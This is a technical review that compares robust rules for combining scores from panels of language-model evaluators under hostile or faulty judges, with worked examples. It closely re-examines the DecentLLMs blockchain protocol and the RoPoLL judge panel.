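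Acharya and colleagues argue for the geometric median with a different example. The true vector is (2.5, 2.5) on a scale from 0 to 5, and a bad judge sends (0, 5). They say that the coordinate-wise median does not detect the outlier because each score is within the valid range, while the geometric median reduces the vector's weight because it is far from the others. The two rules do work differently, but the example does not show a difference in accuracy. If three good judges send (2.4, 2.5), (2.5, 2.6) and (2.6, 2.4), both rules return exactly (2.45, 2.55). The coordinate-wise median also limits an outlier's effect, because it uses only the outlier's rank in each coordinate.

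Minsker compares the two rules for combining averages of separate batches of data. His guarantee for the geometric median is better only above 165 dimensions when the allowed failure probability is 10%, and only above 15,806 dimensions when it is 1%. These proven bounds may not reflect typical errors, but they give no reason to expect the geometric median to do better with five criteria.

The trimmed mean also treats each criterion separately. In the definition that Yin and colleagues use, it sorts the scores, removes a share β from the top and the same share from the bottom, and averages the rest. The developer must set β in advance to at least the share of attackers. The rule then tolerates any minority of attackers, provided trimming leaves at least one score.

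If β is too low, hostile scores remain in the average. Suppose seven honest evaluators give 78, 80, 82, 84, 86, 88 and 90, and two hostile ones give 0. Removing one score from each end leaves a zero in the average, which falls to 71.1. Removing two from each end gives 82, close to the honest average of 84. Removing more than necessary is safer against attackers, but it discards honest scores and makes the average noisier. Removing four from each end leaves only the middle score, so the rule becomes the ordinary median.

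Yin and colleagues prove error rates for distributed training that show the gain from averaging. Their rate for the coordinate-wise median has an extra term that their rate for the trimmed mean lacks. This term depends on how much data each machine holds, and adding machines does not reduce it. The median of evaluators' scores can have a similar problem if honest errors are skewed, because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean however many evaluators take part.

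### Krum and Bulyan

Krum returns one of the submitted vectors. Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluders can defeat the simpler rule of choosing the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. One sends a distant vector to move the mean, and the other sends the resulting mean, which always has the smallest sum.

Two colluders can do this even when scores are limited to a fixed scale. Suppose five honest evaluators give totals of 80, 82, 84, 86 and 88. One colluder sends 0 and the other sends 70, the mean of all seven totals. The squared-distance rule selects 70, although no honest evaluator went below 80. The medoid, which uses unsquared distances, selects 82.

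Krum avoids the trap by ignoring distant vectors. It takes these steps:

- For each vector, find the n − f − 2 nearest other vectors, where f is the number of hostile inputs to allow for.
- Add up the squared distances to those neighbours.
- Return the vector with the smallest sum, and settle a tie by the sender's identifier.

With f = 2, Krum scores each of the seven totals above by summing its squared distances to its three nearest neighbours. The totals 82, 84 and 86 tie at 24, and the hostile 70 scores 440. Krum breaks the tie by returning whichever of the three has the lowest identifier.

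The original Krum paper requires 2f + 2 < n, so n must be at least 2f + 3, and the developer must choose f in advance. A bare honest majority is therefore not enough. In a panel of five with two colluders, n − f − 2 is 1, so Krum scores each vector by the distance to its single nearest neighbour. If the colluders send identical vectors, both score zero, the best possible score, wherever they place them. The colluders then win unless two honest evaluators also agree exactly and the tie-break by identifier favours the honest pair. The geometric median tolerates two hostile evaluators in the same panel.

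Krum's guarantee also depends on how much the honest contributions vary. Blanchard and colleagues want the returned gradient to point roughly in the right direction, so they compare the honest contributors' errors with the length of the true gradient. With nine contributors, two of them hostile, their formula requires an honest contributor's typical error to be less than about one sixth of that length. This condition has no natural meaning for scores, because moving a scale from 0–20 to 100–120 would lengthen every true vector without making any evaluator more accurate.

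*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduces Bulyan, which adds a second stage to rules such as Krum to fix a weakness in rules based only on total distance. Honest gradients differ slightly from one another in each of millions of coordinates, and these differences add up to a large distance. An attacker can change a single coordinate by that whole distance without standing out. In d dimensions, this change can be about √d times the usual variation in one coordinate.

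Bulyan first applies Krum repeatedly, removing the chosen vector from the pool each time, until it has selected n − 2f vectors. For each coordinate, it then finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to that median. The original paper requires n ≥ 4f + 3, and the developer must again supply f. With seven contributors and one attacker, Bulyan selects five vectors and averages three values on each coordinate.

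The problem is much smaller for score vectors, because √d is about 2.2 with five criteria, compared with 1,000 for a million coordinates. Bulyan's condition requires a large panel, with eleven members needed to tolerate two hostile evaluators. The following table gives the number of hostile inputs each rule tolerates under the conditions in the original papers.

| Rule | Condition | Panel of 3 | Panel of 5 | Panel of 9 | Set in advance |
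|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | f = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Geometric median | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Nothing |
| Coordinate-wise median | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Nothing |
| Trimmed mean | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Share to trim |
| Krum | n ≥ 2f + 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | f |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | f |

### Comparing the rules on one scale

These counts do not tell a developer how accurate a rule is while it holds. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, define a measure that covers most of the rules. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for every possible set of inputs and every choice of n − f of them as the honest group,

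(distance from the result to the honest mean)² ≤ κ × (honest variance).

The honest variance is the average squared distance of the honest inputs from their mean. The result is never more than √κ honest standard deviations from the honest mean, so a smaller κ is better. The condition has to hold for every choice of honest group because the honest inputs are not known in advance.

That requirement means κ must be at least f/(n − 2f) for any rule. Suppose two of nine evaluators are hostile, and seven send 0 while two send 1. If the seven that sent 0 are the honest ones, their variance is zero and the rule must return 0. But the honest group could instead be five evaluators that sent 0 and the two that sent 1. Its mean is then 2/7 and its variance is 10/49. Returning 0 gives a squared error of 4/49, which is 0.4 times the variance, so κ cannot be below 0.4.

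Allouah and colleagues prove that the geometric median satisfies the definition with

κ = 4·(1 + f/(n − 2f))².

For n = 9 and f = 2, the bound on the squared distance between the geometric median and the honest mean is 4 × 1.4² = 7.84 times the honest variance, so the median lies within 2.8 honest standard deviations of the mean. The proof starts from the fact that the median's total distance to all the inputs is no greater than the honest mean's. Together with the triangle inequality, this limits the distance between the two points to 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) times the average honest distance from the mean, a factor of 2.8 for this panel.

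The coordinate-wise median has the same coefficient. The trimmed mean has 6·f/(n − 2f)·(1 + f/(n − 2f)), and Krum has 6·(1 + f/(n − 2f)). The figure for Krum applies to a modified version that discards f distant vectors where the original discards f + 1, which lets it tolerate any hostile minority. Allouah and colleagues give no coefficient for Bulyan. For a panel of nine, the values are:

| Rule | f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 3 | f = 4 |
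|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 5.22 | 7.84 | 16 | 100 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 5.22 | 7.84 | 16 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.98 | 3.36 | 12 | 120 |
| Krum (modified) | 6.86 | 8.40 | 12 | 30 |
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.14 | 0.40 | 1 | 4 |

The trimmed mean looks best when there are few attackers and the developer knows how many to expect. One reason is how it handles an almost evenly divided panel. Suppose three honest evaluators send −1, four send 1, and two hostile ones also send 1. Both medians and Krum return 1, although the honest mean is only 0.14. The trimmed mean removes two scores from each end and returns 0.6. So κ is at least 0.75 for both medians and Krum at f = 2.

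The coefficients are upper bounds, so small differences between them are not enough to rank the rules. For example, in the last column (nine scores, f = 4), the trimmed mean keeps only the middle score on each criterion. This makes it identical to the coordinate-wise median, yet its coefficient is 120 and the median's is 100. At f = 2, the true coefficient of the geometric median could be anywhere between 0.75 and 7.84.

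Minsker's bound can be much tighter for a particular panel. Suppose six honest evaluators send the same vector, a seventh sends one 7 points away, and two evaluators are hostile. The honest mean is 1 point from the shared vector and the honest standard deviation is 2.45, so the coefficient of 7.84 allows an error of 6.9 points. Minsker's bound applies around any centre. A ball of radius 1 around the honest mean holds six of the nine inputs, so a is 1/3 and the bound is 1.15 points. The actual error is 1 point, because the geometric median is the vector that six of the nine evaluators send.

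Allouah and colleagues also propose nearest-neighbour mixing to improve these rules. Before aggregation, it replaces each input with the mean of its n − f nearest inputs, including itself. They prove that this reduces κ to the order of f/n for the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and Krum. However, it requires the developer to supply f, which the two medians don't need without mixing.

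In one test of mixing, 17 workers with very different data, four of them hostile, trained a classifier of handwritten digits. The lowest accuracy with mixing was 70.07%, across five attacks and every rule combined with it. Among the alternatives to mixing, accuracy fell as low as 10.19% with Krum and 39.83% with a geometric median that first averaged inputs in random groups. Small errors can accumulate over the 800 training steps, so the gap may be smaller for a panel that combines scores only once.

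## Choosing one answer from evaluators' scores: the DecentLLMs protocol

DecentLLMs is a complete procedure for choosing an answer, with the geometric median as one step. Jo developed it with Chanik Park at Pohang University of Science and Technology for open blockchain networks, where anyone may run an agent. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers copy and none can alter unnoticed. In earlier systems for such networks, a leader agent proposes an answer and the others vote on whether to accept it. DecentLLMs has no leader and compares all the answers at once.

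### The leader-based designs it replaces

Jo compares DecentLLMs with two leader-based systems. *BlockAgents* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) also divides the agents into workers and evaluators. By Jo's account, the evaluators race to assemble a block, a bundle of records containing their assessments and the rewards due. The first to broadcast a valid block becomes the leader. The other evaluators debate that block over several rounds and add it to the blockchain once a majority votes for it. If the leader cannot win a majority within a set number of rounds, the process restarts with a new leader.

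*A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the other system, Trusted MultiLLMN, designed for networks in which every model both answers and votes. The model that receives the user's question acts as leader and sends the question and its own answer to the other models, which each write an answer too. A model votes 0 if it judges its own answer to be better than the leader's and 1 otherwise. Each vote's weight depends on the quality of that model's answers and on how much the leader trusts it. The leader's answer passes this vote if the votes in favour, including the leader's own, carry more than two-thirds of the total weight. A second round of confirmations must then reach two-thirds as well. If the first vote falls short, Luo and colleagues' published algorithm ends the attempt, while Jo describes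 a new leader taking over.

Jo objects that a hostile leader can waste a whole round. Several hostile leaders in a row add up to a longer delay, because each failed round requires more calls to slow language models. In Jo's simulation of this worst case, the leader-based approach's delay grew almost in proportion to the number of hostile agents, while DecentLLMs' delay stayed constant.

Jo also objects that a vote on one proposal can approve a mediocre answer when better ones exist. Suppose seven agents have answers of different quality and the agent with the fourth-best answer leads. The three agents with worse answers vote for the leader's answer, and with the leader's own vote they make a majority of four. The agents never vote on the three better answers. This can happen even when every agent is honest.

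Luo and colleagues tested their design by asking 15 volunteers to rate answers to questions on memory, daily life, art, logic and programming. Satisfaction was on average 20.5% higher than with a single model and 8.8% higher than with a group of models that did not vote. However, the same volunteers had rated the models on the same questions to set the voting weights, which favours the weighted system. In a further test with 20 road accidents, the volunteers gave the chosen instructions for avoiding the accident a mean of 92.25 out of 100, against 86 to 88 for each of the four models alone. The system put all four models' instructions to a vote, so it compared several proposals, as DecentLLMs does.

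### From a question to one answer

DecentLLMs handles a question in three phases.

In the first phase, the user sends the question to all the workers. Each worker calls its own language model and sends the answer to every evaluator. A hostile worker might send different answers to different evaluators, so the agents use Byzantine reliable broadcast, a protocol that ensures all honest receivers end up with the same message. They also sign their messages so nobody can forge another agent's answer or scores. The protocol assumes that messages arrive within a known time, and Jo advises a generous time limit because some models are much slower than others.

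In the second phase, every evaluator scores every answer on five criteria:

- factual contradiction (claims that conflict with established facts)
- factual fabrication (invented facts)
- instruction inconsistency (failure to address the question)
- context inconsistency (departure from the context of the question)
- logical inconsistency (faulty reasoning)

Each criterion is named after a fault, but a high score on the 0–20 scale means the answer is free of that fault, and 10 is neutral. The evaluator's model receives all the answers in one prompt, along with an example of how to score a good, a moderate and a bad answer. It returns its scores in JSON.

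In the third phase, the evaluators send each other their score vectors, again by reliable broadcast. Every honest evaluator then has the same set of vectors and computes the geometric median of the vectors for each answer. Jo's program uses Weiszfeld's method with at most 1,000 steps and a tolerance of 0.00001. The answer with the highest "robust score" wins. Each evaluator sends the winner to the user, who receives the same answer from a majority of them. The evaluators also record the question, answers, scores and signatures on the blockchain. These records can later be used as evidence for changing each group's membership.

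When answers tie, DecentLLMs chooses the one with the largest hash. A hash function turns a text into a number that is easy to compute, but it is hard to find a text that gives a chosen number. DecentLLMs hashes each answer together with the hash of the latest block, so a worker cannot work out which wording would win a tie before that block exists. A worker that already knows the block's hash could still try several wordings and send the one with the largest hash.

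Jo defines the robust score as the geometric median, which is a vector of five numbers, but does not say how this vector becomes a single score. Jo most likely adds up the five numbers, because the published robust scores are on the same scale of 0 to 100 as the evaluators' totals. Other methods, such as weighting the criteria or ranking answers by their worst score, could choose a different winner.

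Jo chose the geometric median over Krum and Bulyan because it tolerates more hostile evaluators, and argues that it requires an acceptable amount of computation for five criteria and a small panel. Jo gives Krum's limit as ⌊(n − 2)/2⌋ hostile evaluators. For panels of even size, this equals the geometric median's limit, but Krum's original condition allows one fewer. Jo does not compare the geometric median with the coordinate-wise median or the ordinary median of totals, which tolerate as many hostile evaluators and are simpler to compute.

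### The accuracy test

Jo tested DecentLLMs on 100 random questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Up to nine workers ran small open models, from Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters to Gemma3 with 27 billion. The evaluators ran much stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. DecentLLMs chose the correct answer to 71 questions. Jo reports 64 correct answers for a system that requires two-thirds of the votes and 50 for one that requires a majority.

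The figures of 64 and 50 come from an assumption about how the leader's answer ranks, since Jo did not run BlockAgents or Trusted MultiLLMN and no agents voted. For N workers, Jo assumed that the leader's answer ranked ⌈(N + 1)/3⌉ under the two-thirds rule and ⌈(N + 1)/2⌉ under the majority rule, where the brackets mean rounding up. With nine workers, these are the fourth- and fifth-ranked answers. The fourth-ranked answer would get six of the nine votes, from its author and the five agents with worse answers, and the fifth-ranked answer would get five.

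The fourth and fifth answers are the worst that can still pass under the two-thirds and majority rules, respectively. If the leader were chosen at random, higher-ranked answers would also pass, and the average rank of an accepted answer would be 2.5 instead of 4 under the two-thirds rule and 3 instead of 5 under the majority rule. The test therefore compares DecentLLMs with the least favourable outcome of each rival system. It is best read as a measurement of the ranking, with the top answer right 71 times, the fourth 64 times and the fifth 50 times.

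Jo reports no result for majority voting over answers, which would count the letters that the workers chose and need no evaluators. Jo also did not ask the evaluators to answer the questions themselves, although their models were stronger than the workers'. A user who can afford those evaluators would want to know whether one of them alone gets more than 71 right.

The difference of 7 between 71 and 64 is also small for 100 questions. If the two results came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

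√(0.71 × 0.29/100 + 0.64 × 0.36/100) = 0.066,

or 6.6 questions. The difference is about one standard error, which chance alone would often produce. The gap of 21 to the majority baseline is about three standard errors and is much harder to put down to chance.

The samples were not independent, because all the methods answered the same questions. A paired comparison would be more precise, but it requires the number of questions that each of the two methods alone got right. If DecentLLMs alone was right on 14 questions and the two-thirds baseline alone on 7, the difference would be 1.5 standard errors. If the counts were 7 and 0, it would be 2.6. Jo does not publish these counts.

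### The resilience test

To test the effect of hostile evaluators, Jo had eight honest evaluators score ten workers' answers to one question. The workers were numbered w0 to w9, and w9 was hostile. Jo simulated hostile workers by inserting advertisements into a normal model's answer and changing some of its numbers. Jo then raised the number of colluding evaluators from one, as described earlier, to seven. Each colluding evaluator gave 100 to w9 and 0 to every other worker.

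DecentLLMs chose a correct answer with up to six hostile evaluators, but with seven it chose the hostile worker's answer. The paper calls that worker w0 in the text and w9 in the figure caption, but only w9 is hostile in the score table.

Jo attributes the failure to the number of hostile evaluators exceeding the geometric median's tolerance, but seven out of fifteen is still a minority. Jo's description of the protocol gives the tolerance as f ≤ ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋, which is seven for a panel of fifteen and matches the standard result. The figure of six comes from a stricter inequality elsewhere in the paper, f < ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋.

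The rule chose the wrong answer even though it had not broken down. Minsker's bound still held, but the combined vectors moved far enough to reverse the order of the answers.

Jo found that some honest workers' answers already scored below the hostile one when three to six evaluators were hostile. The best answers stayed ahead because the honest evaluators had scored them very highly.

### Reworking the score table

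Jo published the evaluators' total scores for this question with one hostile evaluator present. For each answer, the table below gives the range and average of the eight honest totals, calculated from Jo's figures, and the robust score Jo reports.

| Answer | Correct | Honest range | Honest average | Robust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w7 | Yes | 66–100 | 88.8 | 88.2 |
| w6 | Yes | 66–100 | 86.4 | 84.5 |
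| w1 | Yes | 52–100 | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| w8 | No | 49–100 | 80.4 | 83.0 |
| w2 | Yes | 60–100 | 81.4 | 80.4 |
| w3 | Yes | 19–100 | 60.0 | 55.6 |
| w0 | No | 21–75 | 48.0 | 45.1 |
| w4 | No | 27–50 | 43.0 | 43.5 |
| w5 | No | 17–94 | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| w9 (hostile) | No | 0–39 | 22.6 | 28.5 |

The robust scores are mostly close to the averages of the honest evaluators' scores, even though a ninth evaluator sent extreme scores. They are not the ordinary medians of the totals, since the median of the nine totals for w7 is 84. A plain average of all nine evaluators would have been just as useful here. It would have put correct answers in the first four places, while the geometric median puts the incorrect w8 fourth. Five of the ten answers are correct, so a simple vote would also have found the correct option, unless all five incorrect answers had agreed and produced a tie.

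We can also use the totals to repeat the resilience test with other rules. The eight honest evaluators gave w7 a total of 710 and w9 a total of 181. Each hostile evaluator adds 0 to w7's total and 100 to w9's. A plain average therefore still picks w7 with five hostile evaluators (710 to 681) but picks w9 with six (710 to 781). For the ordinary median, the hostile scores go at the bottom of w7's list of scores and at the top of w9's.

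| Hostile evaluators | Average, w7 | Average, w9 | Median of totals, w7 | Median of totals, w9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.9 | 31.2 | 84 | 34 |
| 3 | 64.5 | 43.7 | 83 | 35 |
| 5 | 54.6 | 52.4 | 82 | 38 |
| 6 | 50.7 | 55.8 | 74 | 38.5 |
| 7 | 47.3 | 58.7 | 66 | 39 |
| 8 | 44.4 | 61.3 | 33 | 69.5 |

The ordinary median of totals still ranks w7 above w9 with seven hostile evaluators and fails only at eight, when the honest evaluators no longer have a majority. With one or seven hostile evaluators, w6 ties with w7, but both answers are correct. In this example, the average withstands five hostile evaluators, the geometric median in Jo's test six, and the median of totals seven. This is arithmetic on a single question, and another table of scores could put the rules in a different order. Still, the geometric median has little advantage over the average in this test, and none over the median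 of totals, which is the simplest robust rule. Jo does not report running the test with either the average or the median of totals.

### Why the geometric median can fail before the ordinary median

Assuming that Jo's program adds up the five numbers, the failure at seven must come from how the scores vary across the criteria. If each evaluator had given an answer the same score on all five criteria, the vectors would lie on a line, and the geometric median would agree with the median of totals. Jo does not publish the scores for each criterion.

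An example with 15 evaluators and two criteria, each scored from 0 to 20, illustrates the mechanism. Eight honest evaluators all give a good answer (18, 18). Four of them give a bad answer (20, 0), and the other four give it (0, 20). Seven hostile evaluators give the good answer (0, 0) and the bad one (20, 20). The geometric median for the good answer is (18, 18), because more than half of the evaluators gave those scores. For the bad answer, the unit vectors from (20, 20) to the eight honest scores add up to (−4, −4), which has length 5.66. This is less than seven, the number of hostile scores at (20, 20), so the geometric median is (20, 20). The bad answer wins with a total of 40 to 36, although every honest evaluator gave it a total of 20 and gave the good answer 36.

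The honest evaluators agreed that the bad answer deserved 20 points in total but disagreed about how to divide them. Their scores therefore pulled the geometric median in different directions and partly cancelled out, while the hostile evaluators' scores all pulled it towards the same point. The median of totals doesn't depend on how the points are divided, and it gives 36 for the good answer and 20 for the bad one.

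Milder disagreement is enough to reverse the order of w7 and w9. The following invented scores add up to Jo's published totals. Five honest evaluators give w9

(15, 6, 6, 6, 6), (5, 18, 5, 5, 5), (5, 5, 15, 5, 5), (5, 5, 5, 14, 5) and (3, 3, 3, 3, 10),

so each of them rates a different criterion above the rest. For w7, five evaluators each find a different weak point:

The score vectors are (6, 15, 15, 15, 15), (18, 10, 18, 18, 18), (18, 18, 11, 18, 18), (19, 19, 19, 8, 19) and (20, 20, 20, 20, 16).

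The other three evaluators spread their points as evenly as the totals allow. With six hostile evaluators, the geometric medians add up to about 66 for w7 and 49 for w9. With seven, they add up to about 56 and 61, so w9 moves ahead at the same number as in Jo's test. The real scores must have followed a different pattern, because with one hostile evaluator the invented scores give w7 about 93 instead of 88.2. The invented scores show only that the published totals are compatible with this explanation.

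DecentLLMs uses the combined vectors only to rank the answers, so the median of totals, which avoids this problem, would be enough.

### Scattered honest scores

Jo recognizes that the method depends on agreement among honest evaluators. When their scores vary widely, hostile evaluators have more influence over the geometric median. Jo says this caused no trouble in the tests because the hostile workers' answers showed clear signs of manipulation, so the honest evaluators scored them low.

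The evaluators disagreed about less obvious errors. Their scores for the incorrect answer w5 ranged from 17 to 94. GPT-4o gave it 94 and o3 gave it 84, and both scored the winning answer, w7, lower. Scores for the correct answer w3 ranged from 19 to 100. Jo takes the low score of w3 and the high score of the incorrect w8 as evidence that the evaluators need to score more reliably.

A cleverer attacker could exploit this by promoting an ordinary wrong answer instead of one full of advertisements. If a single hostile evaluator gives 100 to w8 and 0 to all the others, the total for w8 rises to 743, above the 710 for w7, and a plain average picks the wrong answer. The median of totals picks it too, by 85 to 84. The geometric median might also pick it, depending on the unpublished scores for each criterion. On the same table, the median of totals withstands seven hostile evaluators that back w9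 but fails against a single one that backs w8, so its tolerance of seven is due more to how bad w9 looked than to the rule.

Jo suggests several rounds of debate among the evaluators to bring their scores closer together, or among the workers to improve their answers. The tested system includes neither. Debate among evaluators would give hostile ones a chance to influence honest ones, which the protocol avoids by having evaluators score independently.

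Later papers have cited DecentLLMs without repeating its tests. Berdoz and colleagues cite it, and the survey *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) lists it along with BlockAgents and Trusted MultiLLMN. Research on blockchain-based coordination has continued with AgentChain, a 2026 question-answering system from three of the BlockAgents researchers. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in multi-agent systems, cites AgentChain.

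Lee and colleagues share Jo's objection that consecutive hostile leaders are harmful, but they call DecentLLMs "brittle under high-variance scoring". They also object that it requires every worker to connect to every evaluator, which their own protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus, does not. Their main experiments compare that protocol with another method, CP-WBFT, and so do not measure how brittle DecentLLMs is. But their criticism of its scoring matches Jo's own warning and the scatter in the published table.

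## Combining scores from panels of judge models

DecentLLMs uses the combined scores only to rank the answers, so an error that lowers every answer's score equally does not change the ranking. Developers who grade a model with a panel of judges usually want the score itself, so that they can compare it with the scores of other models, and the same error would make that score wrong.

### Panels that report an average

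In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed the Panel of LLM Evaluators (PoLL) at a time when most developers used GPT-4 as their only judge. Their panel had three smaller models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On three sets of questions with known answers, they measured each judge's agreement with human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The panel scored 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, compared with 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830 for GPT-4. Haiku alone scored slightly higher than the panel on the third set, with 0.873.

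The panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo. Its rankings of models also correlated better with the public votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models (0.917, against 0.817 for GPT-4). Part of GPT-4's deficit came from its prompt. When Verga and colleagues told it not to "overthink", its kappa on the first set of questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725.

PoLL averaged scores only on the Chatbot Arena questions, where judges gave scores from 1 to 5 and often had no majority, so the weakness of averaging affects only those scores. For right-or-wrong judgements it used majority voting, which prevented one bad judge from overruling two that agreed.

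### RoPoLL's model of bad judges

RoPoLL keeps the panel but replaces the average with the geometric median of the judges' score vectors. Acharya and colleagues analyse it using Peter Huber's 1964 contamination model. For each answer, a judge is competent with probability 1 − a and returns the true score vector plus a random error with mean zero. With probability a, the judge fails and its vector can come from any distribution. The basic model assumes that the judges err independently and that their average failure rate is below one half.

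If all judges fail at the same rate, the expected error of the average is

a × (mean of the corrupted vectors − true vector).

For a given rate of faulty scores, adding judges does not reduce the expected error of the mean. If the true score is 3 and judges send 0 in 10% of cases, the mean is 0.3 too low on average, whether the panel has three judges or 300.

Acharya and colleagues call this bias unbounded because the corrupted vectors can take any value. In their proof, with three judges and a failure rate of 10%, a score must be 60 points off to move the expected average by 2 points. A range check on a scale from 0 to 4 limits the bias on each criterion to four times the failure rate, which is 0.4 points at 10% and 1.2 points at 30%.

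Errors of that size are still worth preventing, but they are bounded. An appendix to the paper assumes that the parser keeps scores on the scale. In the published data for HelpSteer 2, one of the collections of rated responses, the lowest score was −1 on the 0–4 scale and no score exceeded 4.

The assumption that competent judges are right on average also conflicts with the paper's measurements. On UltraFeedback, another collection of rated responses, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored instruction following 0.89 points too low on average, and Gemma-4B scored honesty 0.73 points too high. A model of occasional failures does not describe these constant tendencies well. A developer can reduce them through calibration, by measuring each judge's usual error on labelled examples and correcting for it before combining the scores. Acharya and colleagues suggest using calibration with RoPoLL but did not test the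 combination.

### What the error bounds guarantee

The upper bound combines Minsker's bound with an estimate of how many judges land near the truth. Let σ measure the size of a competent judge's random errors on one criterion, and let d be the number of criteria. The developer chooses an allowance b, between 0 and ½ − a, for more judges failing than expected. With probability at least 1 − exp(−n·b²/2), the geometric median of n vectors is within C·ρ of the true vector. Here C is Minsker's factor for a hostile share of a + b, and

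ρ = σ·(3.6·√d + √(8·ln(2(1 − a)/b))).

With three judges, five criteria and a failure rate of 10%, the paper's suggested allowance is b = 0.2, which gives C = 1.11, ρ = 12.2σ and a bound of 13.5σ. The largest possible error on five criteria scored from 0 to 4 is 8.9, so the bound is useful only if σ is below 0.66. Single judges' errors on HelpSteer 2 were typically about one point.

The probability guarantee is even weaker, at 1 − exp(−0.06), or about 6%. Reaching 95% with the same allowance would take 150 judges. The theorem guarantees almost nothing about a panel of three, though it shows which quantities the error depends on.

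The upper bound also does not shrink as the panel grows. Acharya and colleagues claimed in an earlier version of the theorem that the error falls in proportion to 1/√n, but they call that version incorrect in the final paper's appendix. Their abstract on the conference website still gives the old rate.

The lower bound applies to every possible aggregation rule. In the worst case, the expected error is at least a constant times

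σ·(√(d/n) + a/(1 − a)).

The first term comes from ordinary random error, which more judges reduce. Acharya and colleagues obtain the second by taking two possible true vectors so close together that the honest scores they produce largely overlap. An adversary can choose the corrupted scores so that both vectors produce exactly the same overall distribution of scores. No rule can then tell which vector is true, however many judges there are. At a failure rate of 30%, this argument gives a minimum error of 0.27σ.

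In the term due to corruption, the upper bound is proportional to σ√d and the lower bound to σa/(1 − a). The paper's abstract gives the gap as a factor of √d, or about 2.2 for five criteria, which treats the failure rate a as a constant. An appendix gives the gap more fully as √d/a. If we include C and ignore the other constants, the upper bound for five criteria is 5.8 times the lower bound at a = 0.3 and 20 times at a = 0.1.

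Acharya and colleagues regard the gap as a trade-off for using a rule that is quick to compute. They say the Tukey halfspace median would avoid it but is slower. This median is the point that lies deepest among the inputs, so that any straight cut through it leaves as many inputs as possible on each side. With three judges whose vectors form a triangle, every point of the triangle is equally deep, so the slower rule has no advantage for a panel of three.

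### The experiment with 13 judges

The experiment used 13 open-weight judges, from Gemma-4B with 4 billion parameters to Mistral-Large-3 with 675 billion. They scored responses from three collections:

- HelpSteer 2: 1,000 responses with human ratings on five criteria from 0 to 4
- HelpSteer 3: 100 multilingual comparisons with one human preference score from −4 to 4
- UltraFeedback: 1,000 responses with GPT-4's ratings on four criteria from 1 to 5

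Acharya and colleagues formed four panels of three judges, with total sizes from about 21 to 89 billion parameters. They then replaced individual judges' vectors at random, at rates from 0% to 50%, with one of four kinds of bad vector:

- zeros, as a failed parser would produce
- inverted scores, which mirror the reference score on the scale, so that 1 becomes 3
- bimodal scores, which are the lowest or highest possible score, at random, on each criterion
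- heavy-tailed scores, which centre on a point 10 above the reference score and often take enormous values in either direction

The error below is the root-mean-square difference from the reference scores.

| Corruption | Geometric median compared with the average | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|
| None | Error at most 6.4% higher (median 0.9%) | Not stated |
| Zeros or inverted | Within 0.3 of the average's error | About as good as the geometric median |
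| Bimodal, 30% (HelpSteer 2, 38-billion panel) | 1.18 against about 1.45 | Worse than the geometric median |
| Heavy-tailed, 40% (HelpSteer 2, 89-billion panel) | About 9.2 against about 4,951 | About as good as the geometric median |

In the heavy-tailed case, the average's error is about 540 times the geometric median's. But the geometric median's error of 9.2 is itself larger than any possible on a scale from 0 to 4, so its result was useless too. If the software had moved each out-of-range score to the nearest permitted value, no rule could have had an error above 4. The ratio of 540 is therefore due more to the missing range check than to the choice of rule.

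The bimodal result is more relevant to real panels because the corrupted scores stay on the scale. The geometric median's error is 0.27, or about 19%, lower than the average's. Acharya and colleagues call the differences for zeros and inverted scores negligible, but they give them as plus or minus 0.3. Those differences could be as large as the gain they emphasize, and the average may do better in some cases.

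They also compare the 38-billion-parameter panel with Mistral-Large-3, which has 18 times as many parameters. With 30% bimodal corruption, the single model's error was 1.55 and RoPoLL's was 1.18. When the single judge's score is replaced, there are no other scores to offset the error, and the same small panel also beat it with plain averaging. The test corrupts large and small judges equally often, although Acharya and colleagues expect larger models to fail less.

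A control experiment replaced judges' vectors with the reference scores plus moderate random noise. All three rules became more accurate as the replacement rate rose, because the noise was smaller than the judges' usual errors. Averaging did slightly better than the medians, as expected in theory when errors centre on the true value. The geometric median is therefore useful only against bad scores that are biased in some direction.

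### Where the geometric median's advantage comes from

If each of three judges fails independently 30% of the time, at least two fail together in

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%

of cases. These cases have no honest majority, so the breakdown point offers no protection. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their higher corruption rates cross this limit.

As a simplified example, suppose the true score is 2 on each of five criteria scored from 0 to 4, and every honest judge reports exactly that score. When at most one judge is corrupted, the two or three identical honest vectors determine both medians, so neither has any error. All of the medians' error comes from the other 21.6% of cases, in which two or three judges are corrupted. The root-mean-square errors per criterion are as follows.

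| Corruption at 30% | Average | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bimodal, chosen independently | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Zeros | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

With bimodal corruption, two bad judges rarely give the same score vector. They pull the geometric median in different directions, so it usually stays fairly close to the one honest judge's scores. The coordinate-wise median is wrong on every criterion where the two bad judges agree, on average half of them.

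When bad judges return zeros, they always agree, so two of them completely outvote the honest judge under either median. The average still gives the honest judge a third of the weight. In this example, if judges fail more than one time in six, the average has a smaller error than either median, whatever wrong vector the bad judges share.

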